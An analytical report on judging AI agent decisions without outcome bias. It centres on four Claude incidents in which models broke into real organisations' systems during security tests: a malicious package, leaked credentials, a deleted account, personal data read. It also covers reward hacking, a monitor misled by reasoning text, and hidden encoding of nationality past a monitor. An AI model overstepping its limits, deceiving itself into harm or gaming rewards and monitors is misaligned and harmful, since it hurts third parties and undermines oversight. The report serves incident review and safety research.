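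There are also practical reasons to tie penalties to harm. Baron and Hershey note that it is usually hard to find out what someone knew, so the severity of the result is some guide to how negligent they were. Even when the facts are known, punishing worse results more severely may set a clearer precedent.

None of this requires a reviewer to rate the same decision differently because the outcome differed. Nagel's driver was equally careless whether or not a child appeared. It is unclear whether an AI agent can deserve blame, so moral luck matters mainly for the people who deployed it. A company may still owe customers an apology and compensation after its agent makes a defensible decision that loses their data.

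### Liability and repairs

Whether the decision was good doesn't settle who should pay for the harm. Under strict liability, for example, someone who carries on an unusually dangerous activity must pay for the damage it causes, however careful they were. A lack of harm can also excuse someone from paying. Wittlin discusses contract clauses that fix in advance what a party must pay for a breach. Some American courts won't enforce such a clause if the breach caused no loss, even if the amount was a reasonable estimate when the parties signed. Similarly, a company might owe compensation if its agent checked carefully before switching to a backup and the switch still caused harm, but owe nothing if the agent switched without checking and the backup happened to be current.

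How urgently the company needs to fix a problem depends on the harm it can expect in future. In the invented re-run, the model switched without checking in 35% of restarts. Each such switch has an expected loss of 120, which is 90 more than slowing the writes. Switching without checking therefore adds about 0.35 × 90 = 31.5 to the expected loss for every night with a full disk. This figure is the same whether or not the first such switch lost any data, so a near miss can justify the same repair as a disaster. The company may also need to repair the backup at once, even if the agent did nothing wrong.

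Managers may delay a repair because they fear it will look like an admission of fault. US federal courts generally don't accept repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence. Companies can adopt the same rule for internal reviews, so that engineers can change the agent's instructions before anyone reaches a verdict.

### The written verdict

A written verdict should have separate entries for the blind rating, any change after the reviewer learned the outcome, the cause of the harm, and the reviewer's confidence. Here is how it might look for the failover with a gap in the log, on the scale from −3 to 3.

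| Entry | In the failover |
|---|---|
| Blind rating | −1 if the agent checked the backup (80% likely), −2 if it did not (20%). In either case, it could have slowed the writes. |
| Change after disclosure | Both ratings stay the same. The chance that the agent did not check rises from 20% to 60%. |
| Reason for the change | The log doesn't show whether the agent checked, and data loss is six times as likely without a check. |
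| Cause of the harm | The backup was out of date, and the agent switched to it. Slowing the writes would have avoided this loss. Nobody answered the agent's call. |
| Confidence | High that the agent should have slowed the writes. Low on whether it checked. The backup's query log could settle this. |

The reviewer gives two ratings because the agent may have made either of two different decisions. The data loss makes it more likely that the agent made the worse one, but it doesn't make either decision worse. Averaging the ratings would obscure this, because the average would fall from −1.2 before disclosure to −1.6 afterwards.

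The reason for a change has to name something that was true before the switch and explain why the outcome is evidence of it.

The entry on cause should not imply fault. The switch led to the data loss whether or not the agent had checked the backup first. This entry should also cover causes outside the agent, such as the unanswered call, because the company may be able to fix those sooner than it can change the model.

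Reviewers should state their confidence in each finding separately and say what evidence would change it. Suppose engineers later find the backup's query log, which shows that the agent asked for the backup's status two minutes before the switch and was told the copy was current. The reviewer keeps the original entries and adds a dated correction. The rating is now −1, and the data loss no longer affects it.

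## A full review: four Claude incidents in cybersecurity tests

Unlike the reviewer in the failover, Anthropic had neither a clear rule nor known odds when it reviewed four incidents in which its Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. It gave its first verdict on 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). After questioning the models and re-running their decisions, it gave a harsher verdict on 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

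### Sealed tests with an open connection

All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how well a model can hack. The tester hides secret information, the "flag", on a target machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Irregular, an outside partner, built these exercises for Anthropic around fictional companies. Anthropic told each model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. The prompts set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

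| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A public software registry it took for part of the exercise was the real one | Published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used one security company's leaked credentials to enter its database | The registry removed the package within an hour, and the session later timed out |
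| An internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Attacked neighbouring systems and got into one | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one | Got into the real company's data and, in the run Anthropic studied most closely, deleted a user's account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
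| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model cut off its own target by mistake, and its command for giving up didn't work | Got into an outside machine, collected credentials and read one person's personal information | The model used up its budget |

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 runs and found three incidents. The fourth, from January, was in transcripts that the search had missed, and was discovered in August when staff assembled records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Dividing the seven bad runs by the total wouldn't give a meaningful failure rate, because in most of the other runs Claude may never have had both an open connection and a reason to use it.

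### How the verdict changed

In July, Anthropic judged the three incidents it knew about "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An alignment failure is a fault in what the model tends to do, rather than in its surroundings. Anthropic reasoned that a model could mistake a real website for part of the exercise, because it had told the models they were offline and test networks often contain realistic details. The models had used an open connection instead of breaking out of a closed environment, and had pursued only the flag. The research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it realised its target was real, and Anthropic counted this among its reasons for "cautious optimism".

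Some facts in the July report did not fit this verdict well. Opus 4.7 had recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, and had carried on. Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026. Anthropic conceded that, whatever Mythos 5 believed, the lengths it went to were less than ideal.

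By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed two faults in the models as well as the operational failure. The faults were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September it called these biased reasoning and recklessness, and withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, because those claims rested on what the models had written. Anthropic had also reached its first verdict quickly. It began its search on 23 July, found the three incidents the next day and published within a week.

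*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating suspicious behaviour in models, argues that a bad action alone doesn't establish misalignment, because closer study of earlier cases has mostly turned up benign explanations. In the Claude incidents, however, closer study led to a less benign verdict.

Anthropic trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with both. Re-runs don't depend on a model's own account, so they are better evidence of what would have changed its behavior. AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between versions of a record than in any single percentage.

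### Was there a rule to break?

The protocol includes permissions, and permission to attack a fictional company doesn't extend to a real one. On that reading, all four attacks were deviations, whether or not the models knew it. A reviewer could still argue that the models broke no rule, because nobody had told them which systems were off limits, and "you have no internet access" describes the environment rather than prohibiting anything.

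The ordered test for a justified deviation begins with need, and none of the models needed to deviate, because failing the exercise would have hurt nobody. Three of them could have reported that the flag was out of reach, and the early Opus 4.6 tried to give up. An attack therefore fails the test if the model had reason to think its target might be real and unconnected with the exercise. If the model had no such reason, it made an honest mistake. The disagreement is mostly about what each model had reason to believe and whether it checked.

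Anthropic found no attempt by any of the models to hide its actions, though not hiding them is less than reporting them. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of the July report had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

### Mythos 5

Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action, committed to publishing the package at about the 67th, and published it at about the 1,400th. In between, it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to register with, and briefly tried to get money to pay for one. A reviewer should rate the commitment and the publication separately, because the model had seen far more evidence by the time it published.

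To find out how clear that evidence was, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning described the result as real in three places, or about 1% of steps. It described the result as part of the simulation in 72% of steps and didn't address the question in the other 27%.

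The fresh copies didn't know how the run had ended, so this is close to a blind review, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, whereas Mythos 5 had to raise the question itself. The copies also lacked the earlier context, including the statement that there was no internet access. That statement gave Mythos 5 a reason to read ambiguous results as simulated. A fairer test would give the copies the original prompt and the tool results so far, but not Mythos 5's reasoning. Even so, a 78-point gap is hard to explain by the wording of a question, particularly when Mythos 5 never systematically tested where it was.

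Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, even though the evidence that the systems were real had grown. After the harness condensed the context for the second time, the share jumped to about 40%, which suggests that the model's own accumulated text had been lowering it.

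The answers also depended on their apparent audience. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't see, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some risk, Anthropic asked why it was carrying on. It withdrew the admission in 56% of those cases, and stopped or did less in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2% when Anthropic pressed it. Even a 5% chance of attacking strangers is too high a risk to take to avoid failing an exercise.

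Signs of a real system changed what the model wrote but not how often it acted outside its test environment. In re-runs from the moment of commitment, adding these signs raised the share in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went on to act outside the test environment in about 45% of re-runs with or without them. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

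Anthropic then tried reminding the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Model turns since the reminder | Re-runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

In most re-runs, three turns of the model's own activity were enough to override the instruction. Anthropic suspects that the same momentum contributed to the biased reading of evidence. It also found this pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model records.

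Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words gave weaker evidence. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the translation described them as real. These translations can contain made-up details, so Anthropic treats the mismatch only as a hint that the model doubted what it wrote.

The model's reasoning also misled an AI judge. Anthropic ran an existing monitor for sabotage and unusual recklessness over the finished record, and the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. It flagged about 50% after Anthropic removed the chain of thought. This is a good reason for judges to read the tool results first, but not to discard the reasoning, because the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model hadn't written about the harm it had caused.

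A reviewer could reasonably rate the commitment −2 on the scale from −3 to 3, and the publication −3. Someone who gives more weight to the false statement about internet access might rate the commitment −1. That statement is a weaker defense of the publication, which came after more than a thousand further actions on the real internet.

Reviewers could also disagree about whether Mythos 5 knew what it was doing or had deceived itself. Anthropic found no sign in the model's reasoning that it was aware of being dishonest, though some of its answers contradicted each other. A competent operator would have stopped in either case, so the rating stays the same. But the distinction affects how to fix the problem, because a model that deceives itself needs different training from one that conceals what it knows.

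### The internal research model

The research model did much better at checking. After its target disappeared, it used roughly 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It then mistook the neighbouring systems for other contestants' targets and attacked them. Even if it had been right, nobody had assigned it those machines.

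In its reasoning, the model treated 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence to be signs of a real system. Some evidence, such as implausibly fast replies, did wrongly suggest a simulation, so this model had a better excuse than Mythos 5. But it reached the same conclusion in 75% of re-runs, so the error was not a fluke. When Anthropic later accused it of bias, it conceded at least part of the accusation every time.

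Later the model saw a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. That was plainly the right decision given what it knew at the time. In July, Anthropic took it as a sign that more advanced models might respond better, but cautioned that it would need more tests to be sure.

In the re-runs, the model stopped within ten actions of that point in only 5.5% of cases. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, so the evidence that the company was real did affect its behavior. It always stopped when Anthropic wrote into its reasoning that the company was real, but that edit gave the model the conclusion it usually failed to reach. The incident ended well because the model made a sound decision that it would rarely have made again.

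The 5.5% covers only one stretch of ten actions, and the model might have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch, its chance of stopping within ten stretches would be 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or 43%. But the stretches probably aren't independent, because each begins with everything the model wrote in the one before, and a model that has just explained away one company's name can reuse the explanation for the next. At the other extreme, 5.5% of continuations would stop in the first stretch and the rest never would, so the chance after ten stretches would still be 5.5%. Anthropic doesn't know which figure is closer to the truth, and neither would hold if the rate changed as new evidence appeared.

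The model gave up the task much more readily than it doubted its targets. Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason for thinking the environment had failed. In re-runs that started when the target went down, it always gave up within four turns. In re-runs that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. Without this option, it kept searching. When Anthropic showed it only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real, it attacked none of the real targets but always looked for others that might be simulated.

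A reviewer might rate the attack −2 and the decision to stop +3. A reviewer who gives credit for the long investigation could raise the attack's rating to −1. Neither rating should change how much the company trusts the model next time, because that depends on the 5.5%.

### Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 did not have the excuse of believing the company was fictional. Asked at various points whether the company was a real, operating business, it said yes in 89% of answers. In 75% it also said it was authorised to access the system. It reasoned that it could reach the website from the exercise network and that the name matched. In re-runs of key moments, it questioned ownership or permission in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

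Anthropic also asked the model how likely it thought each explanation of the system was. On average, it gave 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. The model didn't check whether it was attacking an unconnected company, although by its own estimate the chance of that was one in four.

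When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation, the model conceded every time that it had none. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic also told the model to say what it should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant, which encourages it to admit it had none. The re-runs give better evidence, since Anthropic changed one thing in the record and counted how often the model still acted against the real company.

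| Change to the record | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A registration record of a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system denying access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| An operator's message forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made no difference, since the model already accepted that, but notices about permission made a large difference. The percentages are all consistent with 48 re-runs per version. If there were 48, the true rate behind the zero in the last row could still be as high as about 6%.

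Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether this decision was worse than Mythos 5's. In July, Anthropic said the Opus 4.7 incident had the most serious impact. In September it was most worried about Mythos 5, though it believes that model's package reached only security companies that install new software in isolation to inspect it. Opus 4.7 ranks first by damage, but Mythos 5 ranks first by how the models respond to evidence, because a plain notice deterred most of Opus 4.7's attacks while strong cues barely affected Mythos 5. For the decision itself, −3 seems fair, or −2 if a reviewer thinks the matching name gave the model a respectable reason to believe it had permission.

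### The early Opus 4.6

The early Opus 4.6 made its task impossible by giving the target the same network address as another machine. It recognised this and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. It tried the command seven more times over the rest of the run. Between those attempts, it found a way to the internet and broke into a stranger's machine.

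Claude never described its surroundings as simulated, but 87% of its reasoning passages treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. About 1% raised the possibility that the systems belonged to somebody else. In one of these, it wrote that the hosts were probably not part of its challenge. Its reasoning never addressed whether it was authorised, though it always said it was when Anthropic asked.

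The model's attempts to abort are the main reason Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the others. They show that the model was willing to fail, which counts in favour of its general tendencies. But they don't justify the attack, because the model could have stopped using its tools, and being unable to resign from a task doesn't make a break-in acceptable. A stricter reviewer would add that the model had created its own difficulty, and that it had doubts about the hosts before much of the harm occurred.

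The rating is perhaps −2, but any rating is provisional because Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment. It has not resampled this record, so there is no estimate of how often the model would do the same. The research model was ready to take an exit, which suggests that a working command might have prevented this attack, but that is evidence about a different model.

### Other models in the same position

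Anthropic replayed the decision points in the three main records with other models, including the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The table shows roughly how often each model held back on its next turn.

| Record | Model that wrote it | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |

Mythos 5.1 did consistently well, but Opus 5, though newer, did slightly worse than the original model on the research model's record. Part of the improvement may come from the method, since the replays use only records in which the original model misbehaved, and the newer models had to continue another model's reasoning. Anthropic notes that one turn is too little to judge a model's tendencies.

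The same replays partly support the July praise of the research model, which was unreliable but less so than most of the models tested. In replays from the point where it had recognised the company, the research model stopped 5.5% of the time, compared with about 14% for Mythos 5.1 and less than 1% for Mythos 5. The other six models never stopped.

Anthropic built a simulated exercise to avoid starting from another model's record. The only way to reach the flag was to go outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person, planting malicious code or breaking into a third party's system. Over 150 runs, the rate was 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is far too large to be chance, but the two-point difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is too small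 to be meaningful.

The percentages probably overstate the danger, because the AI system that ran the exercise was trying to provoke misconduct. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real work involves an impossible task with unclear limits. Mythos 5 thought the whole environment was a simulation in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the rest it thought the infrastructure was real but the people were bots. The newer models concluded less often than Mythos 5 that the environment was simulated, and were less likely to cause severe harm when they did reach that conclusion.

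Anthropic also gave models coding tasks, outside security testing, that they could finish only by probing the limits of their closed environment. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Mythos 5's recklessness therefore extended beyond exercises where it had been asked to hack.

### What the set-up contributed

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been offline as intended. Anthropic and Irregular could have tested the connection beforehand or watched the logs live, but did neither well enough. Some runs involved more than 30 hours of work. The two companies also told the models something false, gave them no list of permitted targets, and in one case gave a fictional company the name of a real one. A target that switched itself off and a broken exit command made matters worse.

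The re-runs show that some of these faults affected what the models chose to do as well as what they could do. The research model ended its task when given a way to exit, and Opus 4.7 stopped when given a prohibition. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that each exercise is solvable, list what is in scope, and phrase limits as instructions instead of claims. In July, it thought a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet altogether. That is plausible for Opus 4.7 but less certain for Mythos 5, which often disregarded a reminder given after three turns, although an instruction at the very start might have kept it from forming the plan.

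The set-up can't explain why different models made different choices from the same record, or why Mythos 5 kept going when signs that the environment was real became hard to ignore. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access, and Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

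It would therefore be fair to hold Anthropic and Irregular responsible for exposing outsiders to the models, and to attribute the decisions to attack partly to the instructions and partly to the models. The model's share of responsibility looks largest for Mythos 5 and is still unclear for the early Opus 4.6.

### Outside investigators

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. It lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. The Decoder reported that METR thinks a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months, and that investigators need to be able to run the models themselves.

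METR doesn't seem to have published its findings by late November 2026. Its list of updates on 23 November had no report on the incidents, but that list is incomplete, since it omits the Hugging Face investigation. Two other METR publications from the autumn are easy to mistake for the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a company document from August. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research.

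For now, almost all the evidence about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which built the models and commissioned the tests. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its reading of the most disputed case, but they can't check its reading of the other three.

The one public disagreement concerns the AISI test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tried, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models knew they were being tested. The simulated exercise can't settle this, because a model may recognise it as a test too.

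## Turning verdicts into training rewards

Developers change how a model makes decisions mainly by training it. A reviewer's verdict enters training when someone turns it into a reward label, and a wrong label can then affect every copy of the model.

### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a person or program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. One common method runs the same task several times and compares each run with its group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on faulty rewards, give the formula:

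advantage = (reward of this run − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes everything the model wrote in that run more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the database agent faces the same simulated emergency eight times and gets a reward of 1 if nothing goes wrong and 0 otherwise. If six runs succeed, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 0.58 and each failure has an advantage of −1.73. If all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, even if some runs skipped the backup check.

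If the agent diagnosed the full disk correctly but then switched without checking and got lucky, this method reinforces the blind switch along with the diagnosis. Developers can instead reward smaller parts of the run.

| Reward | What earns it | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | How the run ended | Nobody has to judge the steps | Luck affects it, and bad steps share in the credit |
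| Step | A score for each step | Shows where the fault lies | Costly, and the model may use early steps to make later scores easier |
| Approval | A reviewer's forecast of how useful a step will be, made before seeing what follows | Luck doesn't affect it | Only as good as the reviewer's foresight |

### What results can teach

In the failover, checking and then switching loses 20 on average, and slowing the writes loses 30. A reward equal to the negative of the loss would rank these two options correctly in the long run, but the loss on a single night varies a great deal. A loss of size *L* that happens with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*)*L*².

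| Option | Average loss | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Check the backup, then switch | 20 | 0.05 × 0.95 × 400² = 7,600 |
| Slow incoming writes | 30 | 0.20 × 0.80 × 100² = 1,600 |

After *n* runs of each option, the standard error of the difference between the averages is √(9,200/*n*). The true gap of 10 equals two standard errors when *n* = 4 × 9,200 / 10² = 368. With that many runs, the averages would still come out in the wrong order about once in 44 attempts. Distinguishing the blind switch from slowing the writes takes only about 18 runs of each, because that gap is 90.

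Training can start before 370 runs have been collected, because each run changes the model only slightly and the effects of luck tend to cancel out across runs. But no company has hundreds of real failovers to learn from. A company would have to simulate them, with the backup out of date as often as it is in real ones.

The reward also has to reflect the size of the loss. If it only records whether any harm occurred that night, a blind switch succeeds 70% of the time, while slowing the writes never succeeds because it always harms customers a little.

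A reward based only on losses would teach the agent to break the protocol, even if the losses were measured perfectly. Switching after a check loses less than slowing the writes, so the agent would learn to check and then switch without approval, although the approval rule is very probably worth more than the 10 units this saves. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward only has to be reliable enough that optimising it improves the real task. This reward would meet that standard only if the company also subtracted a penalty for breaking the rule.

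### Why one biased rating is worse than noise

A result reward of −400 accurately measures what happened on the night of the failover, and averaging it with rewards from other nights gives the right answer. But if the agent checked before switching and a reviewer still rates the switch −3 because data were lost, the rating is wrong as a judgment of the decision.

More reviews won't necessarily correct the bias that comes from knowing the ending. In the invented test with opposite endings, reviewers gave the checked switch an average of −0.4 when they saw no ending, −0.1 after a good one and −1.4 after a bad one. A company that reviews only the nights that end badly collects labels around −1.4, and a hundred more would make it more confident in a score that is too harsh. If it reviewed every night, and 95% ended well, the average would be 0.95 × (−0.1) + 0.05 × (−1.4), or about −0.17, which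 is slightly too lenient compared with −0.4.

The usefulness of such labels depends on how well the reviewer tells bad decisions from good ones, measured as the share of bad decisions rejected minus the share of good ones rejected. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls this figure *J*. In the paper's mathematical model, wrong labels mostly just slow learning as long as *J* is above 0. At 0 the AI learns nothing, and below 0 it learns the opposite of what the developer wants.

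A reviewer who judges only by results can barely tell blind switches from slowed writes. Blind switches end well 70% of the time, so the reviewer rejects only 30% of them. Slowing the writes still leads to an outage 20% of the time, so the reviewer rejects 20% of those decisions. *J* is therefore 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which leaves very little to learn from. If the reviewer sees only cases that ended badly, they reject everything and *J* is 1 − 1 = 0. Real reviewers look at more than the result, so their labels should be better.

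Experiments broadly support the theory, though results vary by model. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of maths questions. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on a test, compared with 75.9% after clean training, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%.

Errors that a model can trigger on purpose do far more damage. In another experiment, a faulty checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the model trained with it scored 0.6% accuracy instead of 85.6%. Luck isn't an error an agent can trigger, because the agent can't decide whether the backup is out of date. But it can influence whether the reviewer finds out about the loss, so reviewers who penalize reported losses also reward hiding them.

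### Full reward for breaking procedure

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for rule-breaking in runs that had earned full reward. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 acted as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, attempting each task four times. GPT-5 also served as the judge, checking six things, including whether the agent had followed the company's policy, described it correctly and done what it claimed. Depending on the model and the setting, between 27% and 78% of the successful runs failed at least one check.

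In the airline tasks, the judge flagged 32 of GPT-5's fully rewarded runs. The researchers read all 32 and confirmed violations in 30. In the other two, the judge had blamed the agent for something the simulation did. The researchers read only flagged runs, so they can't say how many violations the judge missed. The violations vary in seriousness, from leaving a question unanswered to offering compensation the policy didn't allow.

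In one of the 30, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the account, which listed the membership as "regular", then passed the case to a human colleague with a summary that called the customer a Gold member. The benchmark gave full reward because the agent had looked up the account and left the database unchanged.

Another run shows that a result reward can also punish good work. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy didn't allow her to cancel. The agent refused and offered her a new booking, which was allowed, and she accepted. The simulation ended before the agent could make the booking, so it got full reward. If it had made the booking, it would have scored zero, because the benchmark treated any change to the database as a failure. (The agent wasn't blameless, since it had also tried to transfer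 the customer to a colleague after she had refused.)

Reasoning models show a similar pattern. *FAPO* (2025) found that 20% to 40% of correct answers rested on unreliable reasoning but earned the same reward as answers based on sound reasoning. Rewarding these flawed answers helped models improve quickly at first but could later keep them from learning to reason properly. A developer who starts training on successful runs without reading them should expect both effects.

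### Scoring the steps

Step rewards are meant to assign blame to the right steps. In *C3*, Jian, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how badly result-based training does this. They trained agents to answer questions by searching and used a program to flag faulty passages, such as malformed tool calls and repeated searches. In one training run, 29% of the 63,511 tokens in those passages received positive credit.

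The correction reverses the credit within the faulty passage, more strongly when the model was more confident in the faulty action, and leaves the rest of the run unchanged. On seven question-answering tests, the average score rose from 47.8% to 50.2% with one training method and from 48.4% to 49.2% with another. Using the same flags as extra rewards did not consistently help, perhaps partly because a penalty can spread to steps unrelated to the fault. In the failover, a penalty for the switch should likewise apply only to the switch command, so that it doesn't discourage the agent from diagnosing the disk or calling for help.

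According to *TRCA* (2026), developers who want good step labels need people to label large numbers of steps, or software that re-runs the task many times to estimate each step's value. Methods that need less labor and computing score the steps by looking back from the finished run, but this lets the outcome influence the scores. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a compromise in which AI judges score only the steps that software can't check, such as planning. Combining the judges' scores with software checks worked better than using either alone.

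AI judges that score steps have their own weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 43% of a model's gain in reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased its answers. The model had partly learned to produce wording that the judge scored highly.

### Rewarding a reviewer's approval

Even accurate step scores can mislead a model if training adds them up over the run, because the model may take a harmless-looking step now to make a later reward easier to get. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose training each step only on its own reward, regardless of what happens afterwards. That reward is the sum of the step's immediate reward and an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's prospects.

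The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three small experiments. In the first, a Gemini model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed those tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

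In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more critically for some nationalities, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't catch it. The MONA model didn't convey nationality this way. The third was a simple grid game in which the agent could block a camera to score twice, and only agents trained to plan several steps ahead learned to do this.

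In the variation on the loan experiment that matters most for incident reviews, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on results by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring its decision. The smuggling came back, even though training still covered only one step at a time. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer rather than on what happens when the agent carries it out. The experiment was about cheating rather than luck, but it gives a second reason to take labels from blind ratings.

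They also rank ways of producing the approval. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether the step would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. They expect it will often be better to predict how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, which is less restrictive and still quite safe. A blind rating of the failover is roughly this kind of prediction. Scoring the step by its real outcome ranks last, because it amounts to ordinary training.

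MONA doesn't address bad actions that look good by themselves, and a model trained this way won't learn excellent plans that its overseers can't follow. That second limit matters little for a database agent, because nobody wants it to skip approval for reasons they can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, because the possible harm was limited and developers could still notice and correct bad behaviour. The break-ins of 2026 make that advice seem out of date for agents with real access.

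### The case for hindsight

The model can influence forecasts, a weakness that results don't have. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers, using an AI evaluator in place of human raters. When the evaluator rated the advice straight after the conversation, its ratings rose during training while the real value of the advice fell. One chatbot had learned, for example, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't.

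The evaluator then saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchase met the shopper's needs, before giving a rating. Chatbots trained this way said that no product had the feature. Advice on restaurants and university courses also improved.

In a test, 200 people each shopped with the help of one of two chatbots and rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable. True value ranges from −1 to 1. Buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

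| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is good evidence that a forecast can be worthless when the model being judged has influenced it. Farquhar and colleagues reply that flattering a user takes only one step, and that hindsight ratings allow cheating over several steps, as their loan experiment showed. They would keep the ratings forward-looking and use other methods against flattery.

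The reply seems right for incident reviews. The shoppers made mistakes because the chatbot could see the products' features and they couldn't. A reviewer with the full decision file can check the agent's account against its tool outputs, so the agent has much less room to mislead.

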